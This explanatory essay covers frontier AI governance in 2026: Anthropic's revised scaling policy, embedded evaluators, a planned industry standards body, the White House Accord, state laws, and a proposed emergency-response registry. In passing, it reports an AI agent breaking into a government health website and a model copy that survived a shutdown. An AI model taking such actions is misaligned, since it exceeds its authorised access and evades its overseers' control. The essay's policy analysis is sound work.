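Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, drops the promise to pause regardless of what others do, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the world may end up less safe.

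The argument is reasonable for a single company. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, too, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose without falling behind. But every developer can reason the same way. If two companies are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither would have to stop. The condition releases them from the promise when the race is closest, which is also when the model predicts the most danger.

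The old pledge may not have been worth much if Anthropic would have abandoned it under pressure anyway, and a policy the company intends to follow is more informative than one it doesn't. Companies have also paused some work despite competition. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training for weeks after the incidents of 2026, though no agreement required it. A pause of a few weeks sets a company back far less than an open-ended one, so these cases don't show whether either company would accept falling well behind.

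On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", by which he meant developing AI slowly enough for safety measures and independent testing to keep up. He also proposed giving independent evaluators permanent access to AI companies, on the same terms as employees. Anthropic promised to do this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Permanent access would fix a weakness in outside testing, since Apollo Research and the METR and Redwood investigators each had less than a week. An evaluator who stayed for a year could watch how staff handle alarms and could learn about a training run before it finished. But the evaluator might come to depend on the company's goodwill, and a confidentiality agreement could keep the public from hearing about any problems. Without the right to publish, permanent access would benefit the company much more than anyone else. To show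 that it has kept its promise, a company would have to name the evaluators and state when they started, what they can see and what they may publish without permission.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. By September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on the idea together.

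Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have tentatively named their joint standards body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes its reported functions as setting standards for pre-release tests and incident reports, and certifying outside auditors. Reports conflict on whether it has launched, but the better documented ones describe it as still planned. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave a target of the end of 2026 or early 2027, citing people familiar with the matter.

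The companies first wanted federal oversight but gave that up, at least for now, when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. As a result, the planned body differs greatly from what it is modeled on.

| | FINRA | Planned authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The law requires brokers who deal with the public to join | Three companies are planning it; no law requires anyone to join |
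| Public supervision | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and hears appeals | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the industry | Not set out |
| Funding | Fees and fines from members | Not set out; Hassabis proposed that most should come from industry |

FINRA's threats work because a broker it expels can no longer do business with the public. If the new authority expelled an AI company, the company could keep selling its models. It might lose some customers, but only those who cared about membership. Nuclear utilities followed INPO's standards partly because an insurer and a regulator backed the inspectors, and the AI authority would have neither.

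Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that FINRA works under SEC supervision. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but argues that they can't replace public oversight. Public oversight can also fail. FINRA and the SEC both examined Bernard Madoff's firm but missed his fraud, which came to light in 2008.

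Smaller companies have a different objection. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but questions who gets to write them. If the authority required every model to pass tests costing $50 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million would spend half. The authority could limit this harm by scaling its fees to revenue and giving smaller companies votes.

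The three companies could also get the technical content of their standards from an organisation with less at stake. In October, Britain's AI Security Institute offered in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards. It said it was not trying to impose requirements.

### The White House Accord and the Paris call

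On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. The accord has no legal force. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set the first dates, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters and carried in The Standard.

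| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

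These dates make the Accord easier to judge than most voluntary agreements, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor. But the standards could still be low, because each company sets its own minimum and a committee of its own board reviews the result. None of the four steps requires a company to delay a model that the auditor considers unsafe, or to have embedded evaluators.

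The reliability of audits will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The researchers gave some factories a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. The six signatories could copy this cheaply by paying into one fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. An AI audit would be harder to recheck than a chimney reading, since two competent testers can disagree about how dangerous a model is.

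In November six countries and ten AI companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed. The companies that signed promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. It is unclear how anyone would enforce these promises.

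The absences matter most for the promise to shut systems down, which is a weakest-link problem: protection depends on the developer that does the least. They matter less for early warnings, which help anyone who receives them. Cohere signed even though its chief executive had attacked the standards plan two months earlier. A company that rejects rules written by three large rivals may accept similar ones when governments and smaller firms take part.

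On 4 December King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace to an audience that included executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. Under the principles, developers and the businesses that use their models should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. But The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the text isn't meant to shape future regulation. Such a principle has little effect until a court or regulator decides how much each party must pay.

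### How binding rules could remove the gain from free-riding

In the example of the four companies and the $10 million safety tool, each saves $6 million by not paying, yet all four would gain if a law made everyone pay. This is one reason a company might ask for a rule it wouldn't follow alone. It might also ask because the rule hurts smaller competitors, so a request for regulation is weak evidence of its motive.

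The law works only if breaking it costs a company more than the $6 million it saves. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Fines that small are not enough on their own, because even a company that was certain to be caught would save money by breaking such a rule once. Publicity and the risk of repeated penalties also discourage violations.

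The EU's AI Act has larger penalties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, so a 1% chance of paying it would cancel the $6 million saving. The Act applies to any developer that offers its model in the EU, including Meta, which refused to sign the voluntary code of practice that helps companies show they comply.

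American state laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical incidents within 15 days. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also requires annual independent audits, starting in 2028 according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. An auditor could check whether a company actually runs the safeguards it describes, which ordinary readers of a system card can't do.

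Rules that hold companies to their own promises let a company reduce its legal risk by promising less. SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify any important change to its framework, but doesn't stop it from weakening the framework. A law that set a minimum standard for all companies would close this gap, but legislators would then have to decide what is safe enough for a technology that changes every few months.

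Rules that cover only some developers leave another gap. The RAISE Act applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares start-ups the cost that worries Gomez. But a small company can build on an open model and do serious harm with it. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would match the danger better, but a company might then have to run expensive tests to find out whether the law applies to it.

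Congress hasn't passed a federal equivalent. Several bipartisan proposals would require independent audits, incident reports, tests before release or ways to shut down dangerous systems, as Tam notes. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed writing the Californian, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then barring states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). One national rule would be simpler and cover every developer in the country. But it would also prevent a state from going further, as Illinois did with audits, if the federal rule turned out to be weak.

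Australia announced in November that it will make safety and security rules compulsory for frontier developers, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists independent evaluation, rapid incident reports and a new regulator with "significant penalties" among the plans. The government has no draft law yet and hasn't settled which companies the rules would cover.

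None of this automatically funds work that helps everyone. A company learns about its own safeguards from an audit, and an incident report helps others only if someone shares its lessons. California plans to publish anonymous summaries of the reports it receives, starting in 2027. New York has set up a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI independently, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, about five times CAISI's annual budget. Neither state charges developers a fee to fund shared research. Such a fee would remove the gain from free-riding on research too, because no company could save money by leaving its rivals to pay.

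### Mengesha's case for a joint response plan

Most of these agreements and laws are meant to prevent accidents. Mengesha (2026) argues that plans for a joint response are the missing layer. Developers' safety policies cover capability tests, release decisions and limits on use, but contain much less about how companies and governments would act together if those measures failed. He attributes the gap to the same incentives that leave other shared safety work underfunded.

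He proposes a registry in which organisations record in advance how they would respond to particular emergencies. If someone steals a model's weights and puts them online, for example, the developer may plan to ask hosting companies to delete the files at once, while the hosting companies plan to wait for a court order. If both plans are in a registry, someone can notice the conflict before a theft happens. A registry could also give each company a contact who answers at night. OpenAI got in touch four days after Hugging Face announced its intrusion.

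A registry would cost little to build, but it would be hard to fill with useful information. Attackers can learn from a detailed plan what defenders will do and how long it will take, but a vague plan doesn't help other responders. The registry could publish a summary and share the details only with organisations involved in the response, as threat-sharing groups do. Someone would then have to decide which organisations qualify, and companies may not want rivals or foreign governments to read their plans.

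Lawyers would also worry about what a company puts in writing, because the consumers' lawsuit relies on public statements and a plan that a company failed to follow could become evidence against it. A plan for all developers to suspend their models together raises the competition problem most directly. The Banks–Schiff proposal wouldn't solve it, because it covers sharing information, not joint action. Congress could instead let a public official order the suspension, so that the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves.

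Plans also go out of date, and nobody knows whether an untested one works. OpenAI's staff missed one version of the research model when they shut down its family in July. A written plan to "shut the model down" would have looked complete, but a drill that asked staff to find and stop every copy could have exposed the problem. Repeated drills would also let the registry record how long each company actually took, which is better than recording its intentions.
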